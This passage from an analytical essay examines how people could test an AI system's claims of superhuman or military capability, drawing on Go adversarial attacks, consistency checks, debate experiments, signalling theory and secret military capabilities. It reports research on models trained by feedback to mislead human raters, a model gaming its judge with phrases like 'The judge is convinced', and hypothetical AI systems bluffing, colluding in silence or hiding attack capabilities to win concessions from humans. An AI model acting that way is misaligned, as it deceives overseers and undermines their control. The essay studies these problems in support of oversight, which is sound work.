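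Persuasion is fairly easy to test by its results. Judges could randomly assign strangers to talk with either the AI system or the best human persuaders, then count how many in each group give money to a charity they had previously refused to support. The judges should see only the counts, not the conversations, since a very persuasive system might talk them into believing it had won.

A claim that a system could win a war is much harder to test. The audience would see the result only after deciding whether to fight, and nobody can run the war twenty times. The audience could ask the system to predict smaller events over the next few months, such as elections, strikes and border skirmishes. A good record would show that the system understands human conflicts, but not that it could win one. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to collect the track records of expert witnesses, and a minister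 with three days to answer an ultimatum is in much the same position.

Such a minister would probably ask several advisers and go with the majority. Goldman shows why this may not help. Suppose expert X believes a claim and Y then agrees. The likelihood ratio for their joint opinion is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

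If an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, whether a claim is true or false, their endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4. Endorsements from two such advisers multiply the odds by 16 if they judge independently, but only by 4 if the second is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Ten officials who have all consulted the same AI model may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

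The advisers' interests matter too. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The same concern applies to AI, because the people who know most about a system often work for the company that built it.

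### Contests, and Go programs that lose to odd strategies

A contest produces results quickly, and people who understand none of the moves can still read the score. The meaning of the score is less clear, as the board game Go has shown. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes another program, the adversary, trained solely to beat KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that one version won 94 games out of 100 after training with only 8 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

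The adversary wins by letting KataGo surround a group of its stones, then surrounding KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but remains confident until it loses the whole ring. The trick also works against other superhuman Go programs and is simple enough for an amateur to copy, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Apart from this trap, the adversary plays poorly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it loses even to amateurs. By the rating formula, its 97 per cent score against KataGo should place it about 600 points above KataGo. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single list of ratings can describe all four.

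The weakness has been hard to remove. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but *Beyond the Board* reports that a version from December 2023 still lost to a new form of it. A "gift attack" also worked against that version, which let its opponent capture two stones for no apparent reason. Some people suspected the cause was the type of neural network these programs use, which processes the board in small patches. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a program built on a different type, which won two out of three games against professionals but lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary adapted to play against it.

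A sender could exploit this by showing its system beating the strongest Go program 97 times in 100 and inviting the audience to conclude that the system plays superhuman Go, even though a club player could beat the system. The audience should therefore choose several opponents after hearing the claim, including humans and programs of different designs.

An amateur can now beat KataGo, but nearly everyone who plays it without knowing the trick still loses, so it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that it was never superhuman. A government facing a hostile AI system might reasonably hope it had a similar weakness. But the researchers found KataGo's by training against the program itself, while an army would have few attempts and might have no copy of its opponent to practise on.

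Generals can also compete in a simulated war instead of a real one. An AI system that wins has shown skill under the simulation's rules, but it may have won by exploiting a mistake in those rules that would not help it on a real battlefield.

### Looking for contradictions

People who cannot tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers cannot both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50 per cent. To be consistent, it must put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50 per cent or more. If it gives 30 per cent, at least one forecast is wrong, though the contradiction does not show which.

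Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rates positions consistently. It rates them from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and some changes to a position should leave the rating almost the same. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change who should win.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating shifted by more than 0.1 | Rating shifted by more than 0.5 |
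|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela put the chance at zero. When Leela examined eight times as many positions before answering, such contradictions became 3 to 6.6 times rarer but did not disappear. A targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

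Leela beats every human despite this, so a few contradictions do not refute a claim of superhuman skill. But they show that the system is sometimes badly wrong, which matters to anyone who might rely on a single answer.

Passing the checks is even weaker evidence. A program that rated every chess position 0 would pass all four without analysing any of them, and a forecaster that answered 50 per cent to every question would never contradict itself about Argentina. A careful liar can be consistent too. If an AI system claims it can win a war, the audience can ask for its chance of holding a city and, separately, its chance of holding both the city and the bridge outside it. The second chance cannot be higher than the first. The audience should put these questions to different copies of the system that cannot communicate. This might catch a careless bluffer, or an honest system that has misjudged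 its own strength.

### Answers that convince without being right

The audience could also ask the system to explain its answers, then judge whether the explanations are sound. This depends on people being harder to convince of wrong answers than of right ones. Training can weaken that tendency, because developers often train AI systems on human ratings, which reward answers that seem right to the rater.

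In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two small models before and after training them on rewards designed to imitate human judgements of their answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Training barely improved the models' answers but made the wrong ones more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent on the reading task (47 to 70 per cent with a different source of ratings) and from 30 to 48 per cent on the programming task.

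Nobody had told the models to deceive, but after training they invented more plausible evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests a student typically tried and failed more thorough ones. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often. The models were tiny by current standards and the time limits were short, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how often a minister with a staff of analysts and a month to think would be misled. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer tests. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 per cent, but it also made empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements more common.

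Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured how well people resist a single AI adviser. Judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then questioned an adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges who were wrong at first switched in 75 per cent of sessions when a correct adviser contradicted them, and judges who were right at first switched in 51 per cent when a mistaken adviser did. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when the adviser was right, so being persuaded was very weak evidence that the adviser was correct.

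### Two AI systems before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person or a weaker AI system judges who is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Debate resembles the interactive proofs described earlier, but the judge has to weigh arguments instead of checking algebra, so nothing guarantees that a liar will lose.

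Goldman suggests that a novice could learn something from such a debate without following its substance. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, polished delivery may only reflect good coaching. This warning matters more for AI systems, because they are fluent whether or not they are right.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates about a passage of text did not help judges in 2022. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, presumably because they quoted the relevant parts. When the debaters lacked that advantage, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the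 question without one.

Rahman and colleagues compared their single adviser with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and ran 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge read one debate, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made three short statements each. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate, while a single adviser again made no improvement. But the judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended not far above it. Their final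 accuracy corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time.

Verdicts were more accurate when judges' confidence was taken into account. Of the judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, 75 per cent were right, though only about a quarter of judges were that confident. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into groups and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

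These improvements are real but small for judging an ultimatum. If a judge is right 70 per cent of the time for both true and false claims, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. The deal in the earlier bargaining example required a ratio of 9, which would take a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time. Judges could also be right less often when the sender is much stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four ways to oversee a stronger system. Debate did best, but all four failed more often as the gap in ability grew.

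Elasky and colleagues studied when debate works, using AI systems as judges. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the solution. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the solver's side, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them.

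In these successful cases, the critic often gave the judge something to verify, such as an input that made the program fail. The judge could run the program on that input even without being able to find it alone. Critics are therefore most useful when a mistake leaves evidence the judge can check, and a flawed war plan may not leave any.

Elasky and colleagues got nearly all of the benefit from a single criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a reply to the critic helped when a model was learning from the verdicts of a weakened judge. The results are compatible, because a model in training has time to discover what fools its judge. In that experiment, the model began inserting remarks such as "The judge is convinced" when there was no critic. Adding a critic created a different problem, because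 the critic easily swayed the weakened judge.

A panel of AI judges may be no safer than a single judge if its members are all copies of one model. Carro and colleagues gave some judges false beliefs to start with and let panels of seven discuss the debates. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The copies behaved much like Goldman's followers, so an audience that wants several AI opinions should get them from systems built by different developers.

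### Chess advice from liars

*Deception Chess* describes the first in a series of games in which volunteers tested whether a chess player could tell honest advice from dishonest advice. A weak player faced the computer opponent Komodo 12 with help from three people who knew more about chess. One adviser wanted the player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately, so the player had to work out who was lying.

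Two liars who recommend the same bad move outvote the honest adviser. Instead of counting votes, the player can watch whose suggestions work out, as Goldman recommends. But a liar who expects this can give good advice for thirty moves and ruin the game on the thirty-first. So a track record, though good evidence about someone who is always trying to be right, is much weaker evidence about someone who is building trust to use it once.

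A single game gives no success rate, and a beginner might lose even with three honest advisers, for instance by misreading the notation. A fair test would need many games, including some in which all three advisers are honest. Asking players about individual positions in which experts agree on the best move would also be quicker and less noisy, and would stop players from judging the advisers by how the game was going.

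### Would rival AIs expose a bluff?

In the debate experiments, researchers told the AI systems to oppose each other, but in a real confrontation the rivals would choose whether to speak. Suppose one AI system is bluffing and five others know how it staged its display. Suppose also that a successful bluff is worth 0.2 of the stake, the minimum in the earlier example, and that humans offer 0.05 of the stake to the first system that proves the display was faked. To keep the rivals quiet, the bluffer has to promise each of them at least 0.05, or 0.25 in total, which is more than the bluff is worth. The bluffer also has nothing to give them until the bluff succeeds, and by then it has no reason to keep its promises.

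This reasoning depends on the rivals having different goals. Five copies of one model, or five models with similar goals, might stay silent without being offered anything in return. Even competing systems may share an interest in humans believing that AI systems are powerful, which would improve every system's bargaining position. A rival that planned to use the same trick later would not want to teach humans to recognise it. Nobody has run an experiment showing how often these motives would outweigh a reward, and the answer probably depends on how the systems were trained.

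Rivals might also falsely accuse a strong system of bluffing, since humans who refuse it concessions may have more left to offer its competitors. An accusation without evidence is as easy to make as a claim of strength. People may also handle accusations badly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read ten statements, each with an invented AI verdict of truthful or deceptive and a stated level of confidence. As the title indicates, they tended to reject confident verdicts of deception even when they should have accepted them.

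The audience can learn more from rivals by asking them to fake the display than by asking whether they think it is genuine. It could give them a weak system that certainly lacks the claimed capability and reward any rival that uses it to reproduce the display. If one succeeds, the audience can see that a bluffer could have done the same, and the display's likelihood ratio falls. If they all fail, the audience learns less, because a rival that wanted the bluff to work would fail on purpose.

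## Costly signals and signals that cannot be faked

If no trustworthy rival will try to reproduce a display, the audience can instead ask how much a sender without the capability would have had to give up to stage it. A bluff is not worth attempting if the sender must give up more than it could gain.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this reasoning succeeds for employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any sender, and a certain display costs a capable sender 2 and an incapable one 12. The capable sender gains 8 by making the display, while the incapable sender would lose 2 and so doesn't make it. An audience that sees such a display, called a *costly signal*, can therefore conclude that the sender is capable.

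Even a costly display separates capable senders from incapable ones only if the value of being believed lies between their costs. If being believed is worth 10, every sender would make a display that cost them all 9, and none would make one that cost them all 11. A display can also stop working when the stakes rise. If being believed were worth 15, an incapable sender whose cost is 12 would gain 3 by bluffing. Evidence that is good enough to award a research contract may therefore be too weak for a negotiation over who controls a country.

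In Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive worker is worth 1. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1, because unproductive workers find studying harder. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to the rest. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. An unproductive worker who studies would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. So only the productive workers study, and the employers' rule correctly identifies them, even though education in this model doesn't make anyone more productive.

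Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups, and a higher one only wastes more effort. If half the workers are productive and nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average, 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5 units, both groups are worse off than if nobody studied.

Sometimes everyone sends a costly signal and observers learn nothing from it. If employers assume that an applicant with less than 0.4 units of education must be unproductive, productive and unproductive applicants both do best by getting exactly 0.4, and employers still cannot tell them apart. AI developers may be in this position when they all publish results from the same expensive tests because leaving them out would look bad. There may also be no signal with a suitable cost. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one would cost too little to reliably deter unproductive workers, and three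 would cost too much for productive ones.

### Who gains most from being believed

The first example assumed that every sender gains equally from being believed, which is doubtful in a confrontation. In the earlier bargaining example, a strong AI had a 0.9 chance of winning a war, a weak one had a 0.5 chance, and each side lost 0.1 of the stake by fighting. Suppose the two sides always settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range. A weak AI gets 0.5 if the humans know it is weak and 0.9 if they think it is strong, so it gains 0.4 from being believed. A strong AI that the humans disbelieve can fight and expect 0.8, so it gains only 0.1 from being believed. The strong AI must therefore lose less than 0.1 by making the display, and the weak one must lose more than 0.4.

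### Senders with money but no capability

In the earlier example, the display costs a capable sender 2 and an incapable sender 12. Suppose that one incapable sender in ten has so much money or computing power that the display costs it only 2 as well. Every capable sender and a tenth of the incapable ones then make the display, so the likelihood ratio is 10. An audience that initially gave the sender a 10 per cent chance of being capable should raise that to 53 per cent. If a third of incapable senders have such resources, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 25 per cent. Organisations that claim to have powerful AI usually have a lot of money and computing power, so the true ratio for such a display may be close to 1.

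Spence notes that a signal can be easier to send for people with one kind of ability but not for people with another, so the same qualification may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A display is evidence of whatever made it easy for the sender to produce. If either the claimed capability or a lot of money would make it easy, the audience learns only that the sender has at least one of them.

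### Signals and indices

Spence distinguished *signals*, such as education, which an applicant can change, from *indices*, such as age, which an applicant cannot. He borrowed the terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* examined how states judge one another. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis contrasted signals that a state can send "on the cheap" with indices that are too costly or too integral to the state to fake. A speech promising peace would be a signal that is easy to send. A country's number of shipyards is closer to an index of how fast it could build a navy.

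The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper use *index* more strictly. In the philosopher Ben Fraser's summary, it is a signal that an individual cannot give without having the relevant quality. Their meaning is the useful one here, because a trait that someone cannot change may still be uninformative. An applicant's age, for example, may be no guide to how well they would do the job.

Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, distinguish costly signals, which are too costly to fake, from indices, which cannot be faked. In practice there is no sharp line between the two. Spence observes that people who could fake a sign don't bother when faking it costs far more than they could gain, so lenders, for instance, can treat home ownership as if it were an index. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*,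 doubt that biologists have shown the standard examples to be indices. A red deer stag's roar indicates his size, supposedly because only a large stag has a long enough vocal tract to make the deepest sounds. But it is very hard to find out whether a small stag cannot sound bigger or would just lose more than he gained by trying.

The distinction still matters to an audience, because a costly signal works only if the audience is right about what the sender wants and what resources it has. An AI system might value things that no human would, or have resources that nobody knows about. An index works regardless of the sender's motives, but only if the sender lacks the tools to fake it. In 2005 David Reby and colleagues played stags recordings of roars altered to sound like those of larger animals, and the stags responded as if to a more threatening rival. A person with a computer and a loudspeaker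 can therefore fake a roar that a small stag may be unable to produce. An audience should check whether an AI system could fake the signs that humans cannot.

### Peacocks, waste and the cost of cheating

Many people have drawn the simpler conclusion that a display is believable because it is wasteful. The biologist Amotz Zahavi, the best-known defender of this view, proposed the *handicap principle* in 1975. A peacock's train seems to make survival harder, and Zahavi argued that this is why peahens can rely on it. In his view, a male that has survived despite such a burden must be of high quality.

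*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces how biologists first rejected this idea and then accepted it. Maynard Smith pointed out that a female who chose a handicapped male would have handicapped sons. Richard Dawkins objected that the same logic should favour males with one leg and one eye. Several mathematical models of Zahavi's original proposal failed. Then in 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which males advertise honestly, and said it vindicated Zahavi. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and the handicap principle entered the textbooks.

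In one version of Grafen's model, a male's chance of survival is *q* to the power *a*, where *q* is his quality, between 0 and 1, and *a* is how much he advertises. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies his chance of survival by *q*. It falls from 0.7 to 0.49 for a male of quality 0.7, and from 0.5 to 0.25 for a male of quality 0.5. If the extra advertising also makes a surviving male 60 per cent more successful with females, the better male gains overall, because 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12, while the poorer male loses, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8.

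Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misread his own model. The males in it waste nothing, since each advertises only as much as benefits him. Their signals stay honest because a poorer male would lose by exaggerating, which is almost exactly Spence's condition. Honesty therefore doesn't require the honest male to lose anything. In the example at the start of this section, the display would work just as well if the capable sender lost nothing by it, or even gained, as long as an incapable sender would still lose 12.

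Magnus Enquist had already described honest signals that cost nothing to send, in a 1985 model of animals competing for food or territory. Each animal announces that it is strong or weak, and only then decides whether to fight. Suppose the prize is worth 10, and two weak animals who fight for it can each expect 4 after injuries. A weak animal that claims to be strong gets the whole 10 from a weak opponent, a gain of 6. But a strong opponent will attack it instead of letting it retreat, and it will lose, say, 20 through injury. With these numbers, a weak animal does worse on average by lying if more than about 23 per cent of opponents are strong.

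In a laboratory game that Számadó and colleagues describe, people signalled honestly whenever exaggerating was a worse trade-off for weak players than for strong ones, whether honest signals were costly, free or rewarding to the sender. Számadó and colleagues therefore want biologists to talk about trade-offs instead of costly signals. The dispute is partly about words, since Biernaskie and colleagues already described the potential cost of faking as the fundamental part of the theory. But the correction is useful to an audience judging an AI system, because even a large sacrifice by the sender may reveal very little unless the audience knows what a bluffer would have had to sacrifice.

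### Animals that get away with bluffing

Bluffs still occur. Mantis shrimps are small crustaceans that live in holes in coral rubble and defend them with limbs that can deliver a crippling blow. A resident usually threatens an intruder by spreading these limbs. For several days after a resident moults, its new shell is soft and it can neither strike properly nor withstand a strike, but it often makes the same threat. Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger first noticed this bluff, and the University of Rochester reports that Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations.

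In 1995, Adams and the mathematician Michael Mesterton-Gibbons published a model in which such bluffing persists without making the signal useless. The strongest and weakest residents threaten, but those in between do not. The weakest have the most to gain because they can keep the hole only by frightening the intruder away. A weak AI system in the bargaining example has a similar incentive.

Male fiddler crabs have one enormous claw, which they wave at females and use to fight other males. A male who loses it grows another of about the same length, but lighter and weaker. In 2000 Patricia Backwell and colleagues reported that neither rivals nor females seemed to notice the difference. They also reported that in some places as many as 44 per cent of males had regrown claws, so this false signal can be common.

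A fiddler crab's claw can be long but weak, because the best shape for display differs from the best shape for fighting. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* finds that species whose claws are long or broad for their weight tend to have a weaker grip, though one species has both an unusually large display and an unusually strong claw. A crab that judges a rival by the length of his claw is relying on a sign that usually, but not always, indicates strength.

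Several things keep these bluffs in check. A mantis shrimp is soft for only a few days after each moult, and a crab has to lose a claw before he can grow a weak one, so neither animal can bluff whenever it likes. Challenging a resident is also dangerous when most threats are real, which is why intruders usually give way. If bluffs became much more common, intruders that tested threats would do better than those that fled, and bluffers would suffer for it. (A later section works out how much bluffing an audience should expect.)

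Signals may normally mix truth and bluff. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a game in which one player may badly need a resource that the other holds. The simulated evolution seldom produced the costly, fully honest signals that Zahavi's theory predicts. It much more often produced partly honest ones, where needy players always ask, others sometimes ask, and the holder only sometimes gives.

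### A sender with one chance to bluff

These restraints are much weaker for an AI system that makes only one display. No biological cycle limits how often such systems are weak, and the audience has no record of hundreds of earlier confrontations to estimate how often senders bluff. Natural selection also cannot act against gullible audiences or reckless senders if there is only one confrontation.

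Retaliation could still deter the sender, but only if somebody tests the threat while they can still retaliate. In Enquist's model, the weak liar suffers because strong opponents attack it. If humans are the only opponents and are too frightened to test the threat, the sender suffers no penalty for lying. If they hand over control of power stations and communications, they may also be unable to retaliate when they discover the bluff.

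Spence wrote about job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers have to rely on the cost of the signal instead. AI companies can build a reputation, since they make claims about their systems every few months and lose customers and credibility if too many prove false. A system that expects its developer to replace it next week does not expect to face such losses. Biologists have similarly found that animals close to death sometimes put more effort into attracting mates. Számadó and colleagues suggest that these signals can become dishonest because the animal has little chance of survival left to lose.

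When the audience can't punish a bluff later, it can partly compensate by requiring a deposit in advance. Suppose being believed is worth 10, and the audience sets a challenge that a capable sender passes 95 per cent of the time and an incapable one 10 per cent of the time. If failure carries no penalty, the incapable sender will try, since it can expect to gain 1. If every sender must first deposit something worth 2 and forfeit it on failure, the incapable sender can expect to lose 0.8, so it stays away. The capable sender's average loss from the deposit is only 0.1, so a deposit may deter bluffs without taking much from honest senders.

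A deposit works only if the audience can hold something that the sender values, and money may mean little to an AI system. The audience must also be strong enough to keep the deposit when the sender fails. Even then, a deposit deters only senders who know they lack the capability. A system that overestimates itself will make the deposit and take the test, so the test still has to be good.

### Four displays an AI sender might offer

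Heavy spending is an index of wealth, or of access to somebody else's. It is neither an index nor a costly signal of superhuman capability, because a rich sender with a mediocre system could spend just as much. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that rich people buy useless luxuries to prove they are rich. Penn and Számadó object that he never explained why they don't buy expensive things that are also useful. An audience could likewise ask a sender why it spent a billion dollars on computing time for a spectacle when the money could have paid for a harder test.

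A partial exception is when the sender could have got the money only by using the claimed capability. If a system turned $1,000 into $1 billion in an account that independent auditors watched from the start, that would be some evidence of trading skill, unless the sender had opened thousands of other accounts and hidden the failures. But the evidence would be the account's growth, and spending the money afterwards would add nothing. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme, described earlier, would be just as convincing if it had cost a dollar to find, because anyone can test it.

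**Publicly giving up an asset** can be a costly signal, but only of an ability to manage without the asset or replace it. Suppose a system claims that it can take over any data centre, and hands the one it runs on to the government. The loss would be minor if the claim is true but could be fatal if it is false, so the condition in Spence's model appears to hold. But a bluffer with a secret copy of itself elsewhere would also lose little, and the audience may be unable to rule out such a copy.

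How a system performs after a sacrifice is often better evidence of its ability than the sacrifice itself. A chess player who removes their own queen before the first move shows only confidence, since a beginner could do the same. Beating a grandmaster without the queen would show extraordinary skill. Likewise, if an AI system gave up most of its computing power and then passed a difficult challenge, passing would be the evidence of its ability, and the sacrifice would show only that the ability requires less hardware than people thought.

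**Solving a long-open problem that the audience chose** comes close to an index if people or programs can check the answer, because nobody can fake a valid proof. It indicates an ability to get such problems solved, but it is not an index of military power. The audience still needs the time limits and isolation described earlier to find out whether an AI system solved the problem.

Suppose the audience picks at random from 300 open problems and a bluffer already has solutions to three of them, which gives the bluffer a 1 per cent chance of having the answer. If a superhuman system could solve 10 per cent of the problems in the time allowed, it would be ten times as likely as the bluffer to succeed, so one success has a likelihood ratio of 10. Failure would be much weaker evidence against the claim, since the superhuman system would also fail nine times out of ten. By contrast, the Riemann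 hypothesis was an obvious problem to choose, so a sender could have worked on it for years before making any claim.

**A working device** can be an index of the knowledge needed to make it. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* asked whether the Wright brothers were fliers or liars. Two years later Wilbur Wright flew for less than two minutes at a racecourse near Le Mans, and his French critics admitted they had been wrong. They did not need to understand how he controlled the aircraft, because money and showmanship could not have kept it in the air if he had not solved the problem of control.

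A device offered as proof has to work away from the sender's premises. From the 1870s until his death in 1898, John Keely of Philadelphia attracted investors to an engine he said ran on a newly discovered force. After he died, investigators searched his laboratory and found a three-ton metal sphere in the basement, apparently a reservoir of compressed air. An AI that claims to have designed a battery ten times better than any other should let the audience take several home, weigh them, run them flat and cut them open.

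A genuine battery would be good evidence of skill in chemistry and manufacturing, but it would not show that the sender could make a million of them. A working weapon would be more relevant to a conflict, but an audience that could take it apart might learn to copy it or defend against it, so the sender with the best evidence may have the strongest reason to withhold it.

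## Capabilities that lose their value when shown

A secret route into an enemy's computers, unlike a tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the term *clandestine capability* for a military power that depends on secrecy. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to regain even part of its tracking ability.

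The earlier bargaining example shows why a strong AI might stay silent about its abilities. An AI with a 0.9 chance of winning a war can expect 0.8 of the stake from fighting, and would get about 0.9 in a settlement if humans believed in its strength. Suppose it can prove its strength only by revealing the software flaw it would attack through, and humans would then repair the flaw, cutting its chance of winning to 0.7. It would then get only about 0.7 in a settlement, so it does better to keep the flaw secret and fight. Giving proof benefits the AI only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than 0.1. Humans would be much better off seeing the proof, because they would keep about 0.3 of the stake in the settlement and can expect nothing from the war.

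A weak sender can also use secrecy as an excuse for having nothing to show. The more often capable senders would refuse to show proof, the less a refusal suggests a bluff. Suppose 80 per cent of capable senders would refuse, and incapable senders always do because they have no proof. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, so an audience that saw a 10 per cent chance that the sender was capable should lower it only to about 8 per cent. If only 10 per cent of capable senders would refuse, the audience should lower it to about 1 per cent.

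### When states reveal their secrets

Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this conclusion needs qualifying for long peacetime rivalries, in which a state may gain politically from looking strong. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if it could duplicate that capability and doubts that the other side could counter it.

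Their earlier essay gives a case at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems. It had no obvious substitute, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans said nothing. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted conversations from Soviet air defences to prove that Moscow was lying about it. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Changing the procedures and codes would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

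A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s by letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth technology. The evidence for the deception is weaker, and comes partly from one of the people who ran it.

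Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a state can reveal an ability and conceal the technical data, but his example shows how this can mislead an audience. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while the better American ships looked dull because they kept their missiles inside the hull. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may disappoint, because its owners never practise with it under realistic conditions. A sender can therefore overstate a secret weapon's power without meaning to deceive.

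Showing a capability can also help third parties copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss this risk. It matters for software because a copied attack takes almost no effort to reproduce.

### What Anthropic showed and withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before others had similar models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said it had found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of which were still unfixed. Publishing the details would have helped criminals, so the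 company described only a few of the flaws.

Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD that gave an attacker complete control of a server. In place of the attacks it could not publish, Anthropic demonstrated the model on old flaws that programmers had already fixed. The model received a list of 100 flaws in Linux, picked 40 that looked exploitable, and wrote working attacks for more than half of those. Carlini and colleagues admit that the model might have read about these flaws before, and in a few cases it cited published instructions.

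These choices fit Green and Long's conditions. Programmers can easily repair a flaw once they know about it, but nobody can quickly counter a general skill at finding flaws. Anthropic also expected other companies to have that skill soon. A sender in this position does best to advertise the skill and hide the individual flaws. Security researchers had also long kept flaws private until the software's owner had time to repair them. An honest company that had found thousands of real flaws would almost certainly have withheld most of them too, so the secrecy barely counted against the claim, although it kept most of the supporting evidence from the audience.

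### What a fingerprint of a secret file proves

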